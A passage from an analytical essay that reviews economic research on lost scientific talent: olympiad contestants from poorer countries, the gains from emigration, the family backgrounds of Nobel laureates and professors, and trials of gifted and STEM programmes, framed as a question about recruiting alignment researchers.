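| Log of (1 + citations) | 0.886 | −0.560 | −0.321 | −0.171 |

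In the text of their article, Agarwal and Gaule say that contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate and about half as likely to get one from a top school. Their regression results show slightly smaller gaps of 15.2 percentage points for any doctorate and about 40 percent for one from a top school.

Contestants from low-income countries produced 29 percent fewer papers and received 43 percent fewer citations. The article's best-known figures, 34 and 56 percent, treat the −0.337 and −0.560 in the table as percentages. They are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of −0.560 gives 0.57, which is a gap of 43 percent. The same conversion of −0.337 gives 29 percent.

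Even the 43 percent figure is the gap in "citations plus one", not in citations. Most contestants never became mathematicians, so many had no citations. Zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to everybody's count. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros*, show that such results should not be read as percentages if the groups differ in how many people have a count of zero, because the estimate then depends on the units. Counting papers in dozens, for example, would change the estimated gap.

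Suppose that 26 of every 100 contestants from rich countries write ten papers each, that 11 of every 100 from low-income countries do the same, and that nobody else writes any. The low-income group then writes 58 percent fewer papers, but the log method gives a difference of −0.36, which looks like 36 percent, or 30 percent after conversion. Since the actual gap in doctorates is about as large as the gap in this example, the true gap in papers could easily be larger than the published 34 percent.

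Later work on the same medallists also suggests this. In a set of slides titled *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) used a Poisson regression, which estimates ratios between counts directly and handles zeros. Medallists from developing countries who had not emigrated received 68 percent fewer citations than medallists with the same scores who had stayed in advanced countries. That comparison leaves out emigrants and contestants without medals, so it cannot simply replace the earlier figure. The gap in doctorates can be estimated without logarithms and is the safest result to rely on.

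### How much mathematics the world loses

Agarwal and Gaule also estimated how much more mathematics contestants would produce if the gaps disappeared. They multiplied each income group's gap by its share of contestants, which was 11 percent for low-income countries, 23 percent for lower-middle-income and 18 percent for upper-middle-income. For papers, the sum is

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 = 0.097,

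or about 10 percent more. The same sum for citations comes to 17 percent. The article describes this as the gain if contestants from low-income countries caught up with those from high-income ones, but the sum brings all three poorer groups up to the rich countries' level. The low-income group on its own accounts for less than four of the 10 percent for papers, and about six of the 17 percent for citations.

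These totals have the same problem with logarithms as the gaps, but applying the method to doctorates avoids it. Closing all three gaps would raise the share of contestants with a mathematics doctorate by 4.7 percentage points, from about 22 to 27 percent. That is roughly 220 more mathematicians over the study's twenty years, or 11 a year, of whom about three would have doctorates from top-ten schools. Eleven more people a year would be a noticeable addition to a field with a few hundred researchers, though they would make little difference to mathematics as a whole.

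Among olympiad contestants with equal scores, those from rich countries were about 2.4 times as likely to earn a mathematics doctorate as those from low-income countries. The patenting gap between rich and poor New York pupils with equal maths scores was similar, at about twofold. The gap between rich and poor American children overall was tenfold, but that comparison does not control for ability.

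Agarwal and Gaule call their estimate a lower bound on the effect of coming from a poor country, for two reasons. Anyone who reaches the IMO has already overcome many of the obstacles that stop other children, and the most talented people should be the best at overcoming the rest. The first reason is convincing because the study misses every child in Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had never sent a team.

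Their own results give only mixed support to the second reason, since exceptional ability helps but isn't enough for every contestant to get a doctorate. In the working paper, the gap between rich and low-income countries in the share of contestants who take doctorates grows with the score, from about 14 percentage points for an average contestant to about 20 points for one who scored 35. But high scorers from rich countries are also much more likely to take doctorates than average contestants from those countries, so the gap shrinks as a proportion of the rich-country rate, from a little over half to about 40 percent.

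### Where the contestants drop out

Almost the whole gap arises because contestants from poorer countries are less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate at home. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries were as likely to take a mathematics doctorate abroad as contestants from rich countries with the same scores, but 14.8 percentage points less likely to take one in their own country. Those from lower-middle-income countries were slightly more likely than contestants from rich countries to go abroad for a doctorate, but not by nearly enough to make up for the shortfall at home. A gifted teenager from a poor country usually has to emigrate to become a mathematician, unlike one from a country such as France.

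Adjusting for the number of mathematics papers each home country produces reduces the low-income gap in doctorates from 15.2 to 11.2 points, and the lower-middle-income gap from 10.1 to 5.9. Weak mathematics in the home country could therefore explain between a quarter and two-fifths of these gaps. However, countries that publish little mathematics also tend to be poor in other ways, and the adjustment may include some of the effects of those disadvantages.

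Among contestants who got a doctorate, careers differed less between richer and poorer countries. Those from low-income countries published somewhat less than those from rich countries, though this could be chance, and the other two groups differed little from the rich-country group. There was no clear difference between people from the same olympiad who got their doctorates at the same university, but that comparison included only 594 people. Contestants from poorer countries who get a doctorate may be unusually determined, which would hide some remaining disadvantage. But most of the loss seems to happen between the olympiad and graduate school, when contestants are about 18 to 23 and their names are on a public list.

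The gap in doctorate rates between contestants from low-income and high-income countries narrowed from 24 percentage points among those who competed in the 1980s to 13 among those who competed in the 1990s. It did not narrow for gold medallists, and contestants from upper-middle-income countries, who had been level with those from high-income countries, fell behind them. The youngest people in the study are now about 40, so it cannot show how large the gap is for today's teenagers.

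### Training, tastes and other careers

If poorer countries trained their teams harder, their contestants could reach the same score with less talent, and fewer of them would later succeed in research. Agarwal and Gaule had no data on hours of training, so they looked at how many contestants had competed in an earlier IMO, because those who had would have been through at least one more round of preparation. At equal scores, contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to have competed before (on average, 25 percent of contestants had). This is evidence against heavier training, but it isn't conclusive, because one year in a very intensive national camp could prepare a contestant better than two less intensive years.

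Luck on the day does not explain the gap either. In the New York records, noisy tests could make poorer pupils look more able than they were, because their group had the lower average score. In the olympiad, the low-income group had the higher average, by 3.2 points, perhaps because its members had more to gain from success and many of the poorest countries sent no team. Correcting for luck would therefore make low-income contestants look slightly more able than contestants from rich countries with the same score, which would make the gap slightly harder to explain.

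Differences in taste are harder to rule out. Agarwal and Gaule mention better pay in other careers, and also that teenagers in poorer countries may enter contests mainly to get into a good university, with less interest in mathematics itself. A person whose parents depend on her salary could reasonably choose a job at a bank over five years of graduate study. Her choice reflects a lack of money rather than taste if a good stipend would have changed it, but these data don't show whether it would.

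Agarwal and Gaule searched for medallists' jobs and found few signs that the missing mathematicians had generally gone into other sciences or business, which might have meant little loss to the world. One medallist who did go into business was Nikolai Durov, who won gold for Russia in 1998 and co-founded the messaging service Telegram. Medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely than those from rich countries to work in academic mathematics, no more likely to work in other academic fields, and slightly more likely to work in finance. Among the outcomes more common for this group, the largest difference was in having no online profile at all (9 percentage points), which is why the economists call them invisible.

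The economists could find no profile for 46 percent of all medallists, including those from rich countries. Those without one may still do valuable work. An engineer in a state-owned firm or a teacher in a provincial town can easily have a useful career without appearing on LinkedIn, and that may be more common in poorer countries. So although a medallist without a profile is probably not a prominent scientist, the missing profile is only weak evidence that their talent is going to waste.

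Doctorates in other subjects also make up for part of the loss, though it is unclear how much. According to an early draft quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a doctorate outside mathematics, but this "far from offsets" the difference. *Finding Young Einsteins* found a much smaller gap when it counted doctorates in any field. It traced the 100 best performers in each of five science olympiads in 2000. Of those from low- and lower-middle-income countries, 53 percent had a doctorate, compared with 64 percent of those from high-income countries. These were stronger contestants from a single year, and the numbers are small, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone missing from mathematics is missing from science.

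A medallist who became a physicist or programmer instead of a mathematician could still move into alignment research, perhaps more easily than a pure mathematician could. Some former contestants already work in AI for other reasons. Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, all members of OpenAI's founding team, had taken part in science olympiads.

### What emigrants achieve

If the trouble is a lack of good doctoral programmes at home, contestants who move abroad should do better than equally able ones who stay. Agarwal and Gaule tested this with Ina Ganguli, an economist who studies scientific migration, and Geoff Smith, then president of the IMO's board, in a study whose first full version was *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021). They compared migrants, defined as medallists who in 2016 worked outside the country they had represented,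 with medallists who had the same score, country and year but had stayed.

Migrants had about four times as many citations to their mathematical papers as stayers. The advantage was largest in the United States. The slides also give separate results for medallists who became academic mathematicians:

| Where they moved | Citations relative to stayers, all medallists | Citations relative to stayers, academic mathematicians only |
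|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.2 times | 3.8 times |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 times | 1.0 times |
| Other countries | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

The paper calls migrants to the United States "four times more productive" because it subtracts one from the ratio to get the size of the increase. Only 0.8 percent of stayers spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour in the field, and moving to the United States added about 5 percentage points to the chance of speaking there. Moving anywhere else made no clear difference.

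Some of this advantage comes from how the economists classified people. They could trace only 55 percent of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed at home. Academics are easy to find online, so most of the untraced medallists publish nothing, and counting them all as stayers lowers the stayers' average. The effect shows up in the slides' results on careers, where migrants to the United States appear more likely than stayers to work in academic mathematics, other academic fields, finance and IT, by a total of about 60 percentage points. Moving abroad cannot plausibly raise the chance of every kind of job by that much. The better explanation is that the economists could count people as migrants only if they could find their jobs.

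This problem doesn't affect the column for academic mathematicians, because everyone in it could be traced. But some of them may have succeeded before they migrated. The economists recorded where people worked in 2016 and counted their work up to 2017, so a mathematician who proved a famous theorem in Budapest and then accepted a chair at Princeton counts as a productive migrant. Motivation could also make people both more likely to move abroad and more productive. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that migrants may differ in such ways, but argue that the differences would have to be very large to explain the whole effect.

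They cite two studies with better comparison groups to judge how large the real effect is. Kahn and MacGarvie studied foreign students in the United States on Fulbright scholarships, some of which oblige the holder to leave afterwards. Those who had to leave produced 35 to 44 percent less research than matched students from the same programmes who were free to stay, which means that those free to stay produced about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. Both groups had American doctorates, so the comparison leaves out any benefit of the doctorate itself. Michael Clemens compared Indian employees of an IT company who had won or lost a lottery for American work visas, and found that the winners earned three times as much. The lottery rules out selection, but salaries reflect American wage levels as well as productivity, and are little evidence about research.

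These results make it very likely that moving to the United States helps a talented mathematician, probably by a factor closer to two than five. An article in the International Monetary Fund's *More equal opportunities can make us all better-off* (2021) attributes the American advantage about equally to more migrants entering academic careers and to academics producing more, but the final version of the study (2023) attributes most of it to academics producing more. The final version is more believable because the method of tracing people exaggerates how many more migrants enter academic careers.

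Emigrating doesn't fully remove the disadvantage of growing up in a poorer country. In the slides, emigrants from developing countries received about 1.6 times as many citations as medallists who stayed in advanced countries, but 57 percent fewer than emigrants from advanced countries with the same scores.

### Why more of them do not move

In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 610 mostly recent International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from 76 countries. Of those from developing countries, 66 percent said they would have liked to take their first degree in the United States if they could have studied anywhere, but only 25 percent did. Half studied in their home country, although only 11 percent wanted to.

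Money seems to be the main obstacle. Of the respondents from developing countries, 57 percent said that tuition or living costs were a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Only about one in eight respondents, from rich and poor countries alike, said the same of the immigration climate. The economists also asked respondents to choose between an unfunded place at a very highly ranked university, such as Stanford or Cambridge, and a funded place at a lower-ranked one. Respondents from developing countries chose the funded place 81 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the whole sample. These choices were hypothetical, but they agree with the reasons people gave for their real ones.

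The 2021 paper uses the survey and the productivity figures to estimate that contestants would produce 42 percent more mathematics if everyone who dreamed of studying in the United States could do so. The share studying there would rise from 15 to 41 percent, and the estimate assumes they would be as productive as past migrants. The final version puts the gain at up to 50 percent. If moving to the United States only doubled a person's output, and moving elsewhere had no effect, the same calculation would give a gain of about 22 percent. That would still be a large gain from a few hundred scholarships, although the calculation ignores people the newcomers might displace. Agarwal and Gaule have since founded the Global Talent Fund to pay for students like these, so they are no longer neutral on the question.

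### What the home country loses

Paying a poor country's best young mathematicians to leave may help mathematics while harming the country. The country loses the taxes they would have paid and the teaching they would have done. It may also lose the people who could have built up its universities, and weak universities seem to be one reason its medallists drop out of mathematics. A scholarship programme that sent every medallist abroad could make things worse for equally talented children who do not win a place.

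A country loses less than it seems to when a medallist emigrates if that medallist would not have become a mathematician at home anyway. Agarwal and Gaule's estimates imply that only about 2 in 100 contestants from low-income countries took a mathematics doctorate in their own country. So the country usually loses an engineer, an official or a schoolteacher rather than a professor. It may need those people too, and some of them might have started a company or run a ministry well.

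Emigration can also increase the number of skilled people at home. In its summary of a review of the evidence on skilled migration, the Luxembourg research institute LISER lists the money emigrants send to their families, the knowledge they pass on, and the skills of those who return. It also mentions incentives, which may be the most relevant to olympiads. If a medal can lead to a degree at MIT, thousands of pupils may work harder at mathematics to win one of the six places on the team, and nearly all of them will stay in the country with what they have learned.

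According to the development economics site VoxDev, emigration is more likely to benefit the home country if its schools can expand to meet the demand from people hoping to leave, and if it is uncertain who will get to leave, so that many who study for a career abroad end up staying. Olympiads easily meet the second condition, but the first is a problem wherever hardly any teachers can coach olympiad mathematics. Evidence on the emigration of nurses and programmers may also be a poor guide to the loss of a few exceptional people, since a country can train more nurses but cannot easily replace the person who would have founded its first serious mathematics institute.

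Agarwal and colleagues suggest that not everyone needs to go to America. Brazil's Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada attracts talented mathematicians from all over South America, and some contestants named New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi as their first choice. Building such institutions costs far more and takes much longer than funding a scholarship, but it also serves young people who cannot or do not want to leave.

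The contestants' own wishes also matter. Most of those from developing countries wanted to study abroad, and denying them scholarships to protect their countries would leave them disadvantaged by weak universities at home. Their countries would also benefit from alignment research done abroad, since an AI system that escaped its developers' control could do as much harm in Manila as in San Francisco.

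## The family backgrounds of Nobel laureates and professors

Nobel laureates in the sciences come closer than most patent holders or olympiad contestants to the ability that advocates of enhancement want, and most of them grew up in privileged families. *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (Novosad, Asher and colleagues, 2024) studied the 739 people who won the prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics between 1901 and 2023. The average laureate's father was at about the 87th percentile for income in his country and the 90th for education. So the gaps persist among laureates, but these averages are a poor guide to how many potential laureates the world has lost.

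### How fathers' jobs became ranks

Few records survive of what laureates' parents earned, so the economists used fathers' occupations. They found these for 715 laureates by reading biographies, interviews and obituaries, and by writing to living winners. They could find the mother's occupation for only 181. They matched each father's job to one of 269 categories in the US census, and calculated where the average man in that job ranked among all working men in the decade of the laureate's birth.

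For other countries, they used the American distribution of jobs from the decade when American income per head was most similar. India in 1950 was closest to the United States in 1850, when a tailor ranked at the 84th percentile, so they placed an Indian tailor of 1950 at the 84th percentile too. An American tailor of 1950 ranked only at the 55th percentile, because by then many more Americans had better-paid jobs.

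The method is crude for some occupations. It gives business owners, the largest group of fathers, the same high rank whether they ran a corner shop or a steelworks. But leaving out business owners and farmers lowers the average income rank by only about one point.

Half of the laureates had fathers in the top 5 percent by income, and 60 percent had fathers in the top 5 percent by education. One in ten had a professor for a father, although only about one in 10,000 American working men was a professor over the period. Farmers made up 27 percent of working men but 3 percent of laureates' fathers. The fathers of the 28 women in the data were at the 94th percentile by education, compared with the 89th for the men's fathers. Novosad and colleagues suggest that family resources helped these women past extra obstacles, though the group is very small.

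### Slow change within countries, almost none between them

The average Nobel laureate's father ranked at the 92nd income percentile of his country in 1901 and ranks at about the 85th today. The average would be 92 if laureates came evenly from the top 16 percent of families, and 85 if they came evenly from the top 30 percent. In this sense, the range of families that produce laureates has roughly doubled.

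Some of the fall may only reflect a growing number of American winners, whose fathers ranked five points lower on average than other winners' fathers. The fathers' average rank fell by about ten points a century in chemistry and nine in medicine, but by only half a point in physics, though the physics estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as fast as the overall one. Of the four fields, physics is probably the closest to the theoretical work that Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen think alignment needs.

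Novosad and colleagues calculate that at the current pace it would take another 600 years for laureates to come from average families. Chemistry World gave the figure as 688 years, which is the result of the same calculation if it starts from the 1901 average. Wu (2026), in *The Missing Scientists*, reports the same main results from a December 2025 revision of the study, but applies the 600 years to the gap between countries, which has closed far more slowly.

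The economists ranked fathers by income against the whole world, after scaling the pay for each job by the country's income per head. The Indian tailor of 1950 falls to about the 45th percentile, and the American tailor rises to the 97th. The average laureate's father is at the 95th percentile. This average has fallen by only two points since 1901, which could be due to chance. Only 26 of the 711 laureates in the main analysis grew up in what the study classes as the Global South, which includes India, Indonesia, Brazil and Egypt.

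These figures all describe people who grew up long ago. Half of the laureates were born between 1900 and 1940, and people who grew up during East Asia's recent boom have hardly had time to win. The study therefore can't show how good a gifted Indian or Chinese teenager's chances are now.

Novosad and colleagues also looked for signs that better opportunities lead to more laureates. They found that American commuting zones where poor children tend to rise further up the income scale were more likely to have produced at least one laureate. But the number of laureates from a zone had no clear relationship with mobility. The mobility figures also describe children born in the early 1980s, decades after nearly all the laureates were born. The economists call these results only suggestive.

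### Why the ranks do not count the missing

Novosad and colleagues write that, if talent and opportunity were equally distributed, their estimates would imply that more than three quarters of the children with the greatest scientific talent never developed it fully. This figure seems to rest on the same arithmetic as the doubling. If all laureates came evenly from the top 26 percent of families, their average rank would be 87, and 74 percent of equally talented children would be left out. The education rank of 90 leaves out 80 percent. Another method gives a larger loss of 90 percent. Half of the laureates came from the top 5 percent of families, so if all families had produced laureates at that rate, there would have been ten times as many.

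Both estimates assume that exceptional talent is equally common in rich and poor families by the time it matters. A small departure from this assumption makes a large difference at the extremes. The 0.65 SD gap in maths scores between richer and poorer New York pupils corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between family income and scores. Suppose that scientific ability has the same correlation with family income, both follow bell curves, and everyone at least 4 SD above the mean in ability (about one person in 30,000) has the same chance of a Nobel Prize, whatever their background. The average winner would still come from the 87th percentile of family income, and 47 percent of winners would come from the top 5 percent of families. Both figures are very close to the real ones for laureates.

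This calculation doesn't rule out lost laureates. Poverty may well have caused part of the gap in New York scores, and poorer children face other obstacles too. The result also depends on the 4 SD threshold and on treating scientific ability as if it were a maths score. But it does mean that laureates could have the same average family background whether many potential laureates were lost or few. Which is true depends on why ability differs between families, and the role of inheritance in that is still debated. Novosad and colleagues make a good case that genes can't explain the whole pattern, because they cannot account for the improvement since 1901 or plausibly for the gap between countries. Some people must therefore have missed their chance, though this doesn't show how many.

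A more basic limitation of biographies is that they cover only people who succeeded, whereas the olympiad study followed able teenagers whether or not they did. A study of laureates might find that most of them had a devoted teacher, but it could not show how many equally able pupils had such a teacher and never made a discovery. A talent search would need to know that before paying for teachers. Novosad and colleagues can compare laureates' fathers with the general population because they have census data, but they have no records of equally able people who failed.

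### Who became an American professor

University staff lists partly solve this problem, because they include professors who never published. Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing the Ivory Tower*, used lists from nearly all American universities that awarded doctorates, at five dates between 1900 and 1956. They found 37,377 of these academics as children in old censuses, and estimated each father's income from his job, state, age and race. One of the academics was George Beadle, whose father, a Nebraska farmer, doubted that a farmer needed college. Beadle went anyway, and shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1958.

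He was unusual, because about half of the academics came from the top fifth of families by income and only 5 percent from the bottom fifth. These shares were almost the same for academics born before 1870 as for those born after 1920, although Americans born in 1920 had on average three more years of schooling than those born in 1870. Wider access to education evidently did not by itself raise the share of academics from poorer families.

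About 60 percent of academics in the humanities came from the top fifth of families, compared with about 40 percent in mathematics. In general, subjects that rely more on quantitative than on verbal skills had more academics from poorer homes. This is mildly encouraging for a search for alignment researchers, since mathematical ability may be easier to show without a privileged upbringing. But the study leaves out academics who moved to the United States as adults, so it doesn't cover people from poorer countries who arrived with a degree or hoped to get one.

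Family background still matters after the doctorate. In *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026) compared people with doctorates in the same field from the same American university. Those whose parents had not graduated from college were 10 percent less likely to get a permanent post at a leading research university than those with a parent who had a non-doctoral graduate degree.

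### Average and outstanding records

Abramitzky and colleagues then counted the papers published by 12,767 of the academics, who worked in medicine, mathematics and four natural sciences. The count covered the five years before and after each person first appeared on a staff list. Scientists from richer and poorer homes published about the same number of papers on average, but the number seemed to vary more within one group than the other.

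Overall, 42 percent of the scientists published nothing in the journals covered. Those whose fathers were at the 25th income percentile were 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to have published nothing than those whose fathers were at the 75th, depending on the adjustments. Part of this gap may come from the jobs they got, since professors at colleges devoted to teaching have less time for research. The economists adjusted for the university's state but not for the university itself.

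Scientists from poorer homes also appeared more often in the top 1 percent by number of papers. The difference was about 0.35 percentage points, which is large relative to 1 percent, but the evidence is weak. The group contains only about 130 people, and a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in eleven. The economists also tested seven bands of the distribution, and the result was no longer statistically significant when they added academics from 1969. The ranking also counts papers regardless of their quality. A mathematician needed about 18 papers in eleven years to reach the top 1 percent, so one who published only a single great theorem would be excluded.

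Abramitzky and colleagues found a stronger result for new ideas, which they measured by counting papers with a title word that no earlier title in their database had used. Raymond Zirkle, who grew up on an Oklahoma farm and attended one-room schools, introduced "microbeam" this way, for a device that irradiates parts of living cells. Scientists from the 25th percentile published about 17 percent more such papers than those from the 75th, and the difference held in the larger sample. A new word is only a rough sign of a new idea, but the finding fits the economists' suggestion that scientists from poorer homes take more risks in their research.

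A wider spread in ability would matter greatly to a search for exceptional people. If one group had the same average ability as another but a 10 percent wider spread, it would have more than four times as many people at least 4 SD above the mean. If the spread is wider, a funder looking for such people should accept many failures and judge the programme by its best few scholars. But a wider spread in publications need not reflect a wider spread in ability, and the evidence for a wider spread in publications is much better among scientists who publish nothing than among those who publish most.

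The equal averages match what Chetty and colleagues found among inventors, but the two studies differ on outstanding work. Inventors from poorer families were no more likely than others to have highly cited patents. One possible reason for the difference is that citations undervalue people from poorer homes. Abramitzky and colleagues found that papers by people from poorer homes attracted slightly fewer citations, though this could also be because the papers were weaker. The safest conclusion is that people from poorer homes who get into research are about as good as everyone else there. If those who never got in resemble them, exceptional people should be about as common among those left out as among working scientists. That is enough to make a search worthwhile, even if hardship gives no special advantage.

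### Prizes and recognition

Prizes depend on who gets noticed as well as who does the best work. The physicist Lise Meitner received more than 40 nominations for a Nobel Prize and never won, while her colleague Otto Hahn won for the discovery of nuclear fission. Family background seems to affect recognition too. Abramitzky and colleagues found that scientists with fathers at the 75th percentile were about 50 percent more likely to receive a Nobel nomination than those with fathers at the 25th, even when their publications and citations were the same. In *Inequality in Science*, Airoldi and Moser (2024) found that among scientists listed in an American biographical dictionary of 1921, those from richer families had 38 percent higher odds of being rated as stars by their peers, after adjusting for age, field and publications.

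Lists of laureates therefore probably exaggerate how privileged the best scientists were. This exaggeration is probably small compared with the gap in who enters science at all, since the top fifth of families supplied ten times as many professors as the bottom fifth. Prizes also cover some fields much better than others. *The "Missing Nobels"* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) found that leading prizes under-reward computer science relative to its size, so prize lists are an especially incomplete record of talent in the field closest to alignment.

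### Ramanujan

The best-known example of a rescued genius is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He lost a college scholarship because he neglected every subject except mathematics. In January 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he wrote to G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge. Hardy saw that the results in the letter were extraordinary and brought him to England the next year. Ramanujan became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1918 and died in 1920, aged 32.

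Ramanujan's case proves that ability of the highest order can appear in a poor family in a poor country, that ordinary examinations can miss it, and that helping an adult can produce important work within a few years. It doesn't show how many others like him there were in India in his generation, because they would have left no papers for a biographer to find. He was also easier to find than most, since he had been to a good school, could write in English, and had local supporters. Yet other Cambridge mathematicians had reportedly seen his work before Hardy did and offered no help. A search for people like him would need judges who could recognise such work, and if Yudkowsky is right about alignment, they will be especially hard to find in that field.

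## Experiments that identified, taught or inspired able children

Economists study the effects of outside help by comparing children who got it with similar children who did not. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets help, while in a natural experiment it depends on something largely unrelated to the children themselves, such as a policy change or a test cutoff. Both kinds of study have found that help moves able children at least one step closer to research. No study has come close to measuring whether it produces exceptional researchers.

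### Testing every child

Many American schools rely on teachers and parents to suggest which children should take the test for gifted classes. In one large Florida district in the early 2000s, the children who got in this way were mostly white and from richer neighbourhoods. Of the gifted third-graders, 28 percent were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60 percent of all pupils, and 13 primary schools had no gifted third-graders.

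In spring 2005 the district started giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test that took less than an hour. Children who did well went on to a full IQ test with a psychologist. The gifted programme still required an IQ of 130, or 116 for children who received subsidised school lunches or were still learning English. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compared 39,933 third-graders from the two years before the change with 38,132 from the two years after. The share of children in the programme rose from 1.4 to 4.3 percent among the poor and English-learning children, and from 5.1 to 6.6 percent among the others.

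A little of this may have happened anyway, because the numbers were already rising slowly. Card and Giuliano attribute 2.5 of the 2.9 extra percentage points among disadvantaged children to the screening. In similar schools elsewhere in Florida, the share of gifted pupils hardly changed over the same years. Then the recession came, and the district cut its budget for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the overall share of gifted pupils was back where it had started. Because the share rose when the screening began and fell when it ended, the change is unlikely to be a coincidence. The fall also suggests that teachers had not learned to spot these children themselves.

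The disadvantaged children who got in because of the screening had an average IQ of about 124, which was well above the cutoff and the same as that of the disadvantaged children whom parents and teachers had already been suggesting. A fifth of them had an IQ of at least 130. They had lower marks on the state's reading and maths tests than the children who had been suggested, which is probably why nobody had suggested them. These figures imply that the screening found about 90 extra disadvantaged children with IQs of 130 or more in two year groups, roughly doubling the number that the old system would have found.

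An IQ of 130 is still much more common than the ability that alignment is supposed to need. A district with 19,000 children in each year group would have only about 26 a year with an IQ of 145 or higher if its pupils matched the national average. Finding them would mean testing a great many others.

### What the gifted classes changed

The same district also provides evidence on what happens to children after they are identified as gifted. Children with IQs just above and just below the cutoff are almost the same, but only those above it qualify as gifted. Any sudden difference in later outcomes at the cutoff should therefore come from the programme.

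*Does Gifted Education Work?* (Card and Giuliano, 2014) found that children who had just qualified for the gifted classes by IQ did no better in reading or maths at the end of fourth grade than children who had just missed out. The classes did help some pupils who had missed the IQ cutoff but got spare seats because of their high scores in the previous year's tests. Their maths gains lasted into fifth grade. *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?* (Card and Giuliano, 2016), a study of these pupils, found that the Black and Hispanic children gained half a standard deviation in both reading and maths. Card and Giuliano think that low expectations from teachers and pressure from classmates had been holding these children back in ordinary classes.

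Card and Giuliano, now working with Eric Chyn, later found stronger evidence for classes that select by IQ by following the children until they were old enough for college. *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students* (Education Next, 2026) covers about 3,500 disadvantaged pupils with IQs between 106 and 124. Of the boys just below the cutoff, 46 percent started college within a year of finishing high school, compared with 74 percent of the boys just above it. The gain for girls was small enough to be due to chance.

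The programme still had no clear effect on test scores, even in high school, but it changed the boys' choice of courses and their marks. Of the boys who qualified, 71 percent finished their first algebra course before ninth grade, against 42 percent of those who had just missed out. Gifted pupils met regularly with a specialist who helped them choose courses, and they were about twice as likely as other pupils to report that someone had encouraged them to take hard ones. The economists conclude that the programme improved the boys' motivation and habits rather than their reasoning.

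The effect on college entry may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The abstract of the underlying paper, *Can Gifted Education Help Higher-Ability Boys from Disadvantaged Backgrounds?* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2024), gives an increase of around 50 percent, but a rise from 46 to 74 percent is an increase of 61 percent. The economists also had to leave out pupils who moved away from the district. If the programme persuaded some ambitious families to stay, the two groups would no longer be quite alike. Among the boys who had enjoyed school least in third grade, college entry rose from one in ten to three in four, a jump so large that luck has probably inflated it.

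Even so, a talent search can learn from this result that flat test scores do not prove a programme has failed. The result is weaker evidence about exceptional children, because the boys had an IQ of only about 116. Most of those who went to college because of the programme will never do research.

### Summer programmes for able teenagers

Cohodes, Ho and Robles studied pupils much closer to the ones a talent search would want in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (2022). The pupils' average maths score was about two standard deviations above the national mean before they started. They were about to enter their last year of high school, and most of them were Black or Hispanic. An elite American technical university, which the researchers do not name, ran three programmes for them in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). One brought pupils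 to the campus for six weeks of demanding science and maths courses, and another did the same for one week. The third consisted of six months of online projects with a five-day visit.

Between 2014 and 2016 the university allocated places by lottery. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* gives the sample as 2,084 pupils, and the economists tracked their degrees until six years after they left school. By then 52 percent of the pupils without a place had a STEM degree. Cohodes and colleagues report 64 percent for each of the two campus programmes and 55 percent for the online one, where the gain could be chance. Their more detailed estimates put the gain from the campus programmes at 10 or 11 percentage points instead of 12, and it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The campus programmes probably worked,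 but a repeat of the trial could easily find half the effect.

The programmes' largest effect was on where pupils applied. Only 32 percent of the pupils without a place applied to the university that ran the programmes, compared with 78 percent of those with a place on the six-week course. Pupils with places were also more likely to apply to other elite universities, where a larger share of students graduate. The programmes did not work by making pupils keener on science, since 93 percent of both groups already intended to take a STEM degree. A good part of the benefit seems to have come from advice about applications rather than from the teaching.

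That would explain why the one-week course raised the number of STEM degrees about as much as the six-week course. The one-week course cost about $2,000 a pupil and the six-week course about $15,000. With a gain of ten percentage points, each additional STEM degree cost roughly $20,000 on the one-week course and $150,000 on the six-week course.

Unfortunately, the trial is least informative about the best applicants. The university wanted all of its top-ranked applicants to have a place, so the lottery decided only which programme they joined, and there is no direct way to tell how well they would have done without one. Only applicants further down the list were left with no place. To estimate the effect of the campus programmes, the economists compared them with the online programme among the stronger applicants, then combined the result with a comparison of the online programme and no programme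 among the weaker ones. This is reasonable if the online programme helped both groups equally.

The trial also did not follow the applicants whom its participants displaced from elite universities, so the national increase in scientists is probably smaller than the increase in STEM degrees among participants. Poorer pupils, who received subsidised lunches, gained less from the programmes than other pupils, perhaps because they worried more about the cost of an elite college.

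### New engineering universities in Finland

A country can avoid displacement by creating more places. Finland did this after the war, and its good records let economists follow the results through to patents. In the mid-1950s only two Finnish universities taught engineering, both in the south. Three more began teaching it, in Oulu in 1959, Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969.

In *Education and Invention*, Toivanen and Väänänen (2011) compared 2,328 Finns born between 1932 and 1963 who obtained American patents from 1988 to 1996 with a random 5 percent of Finns of the same ages. They estimated the effect of a degree using the distance from each person's birthplace to the nearest university that taught engineering in the year the person turned 18. Aghion and colleagues later used the same approach for parents' degrees.

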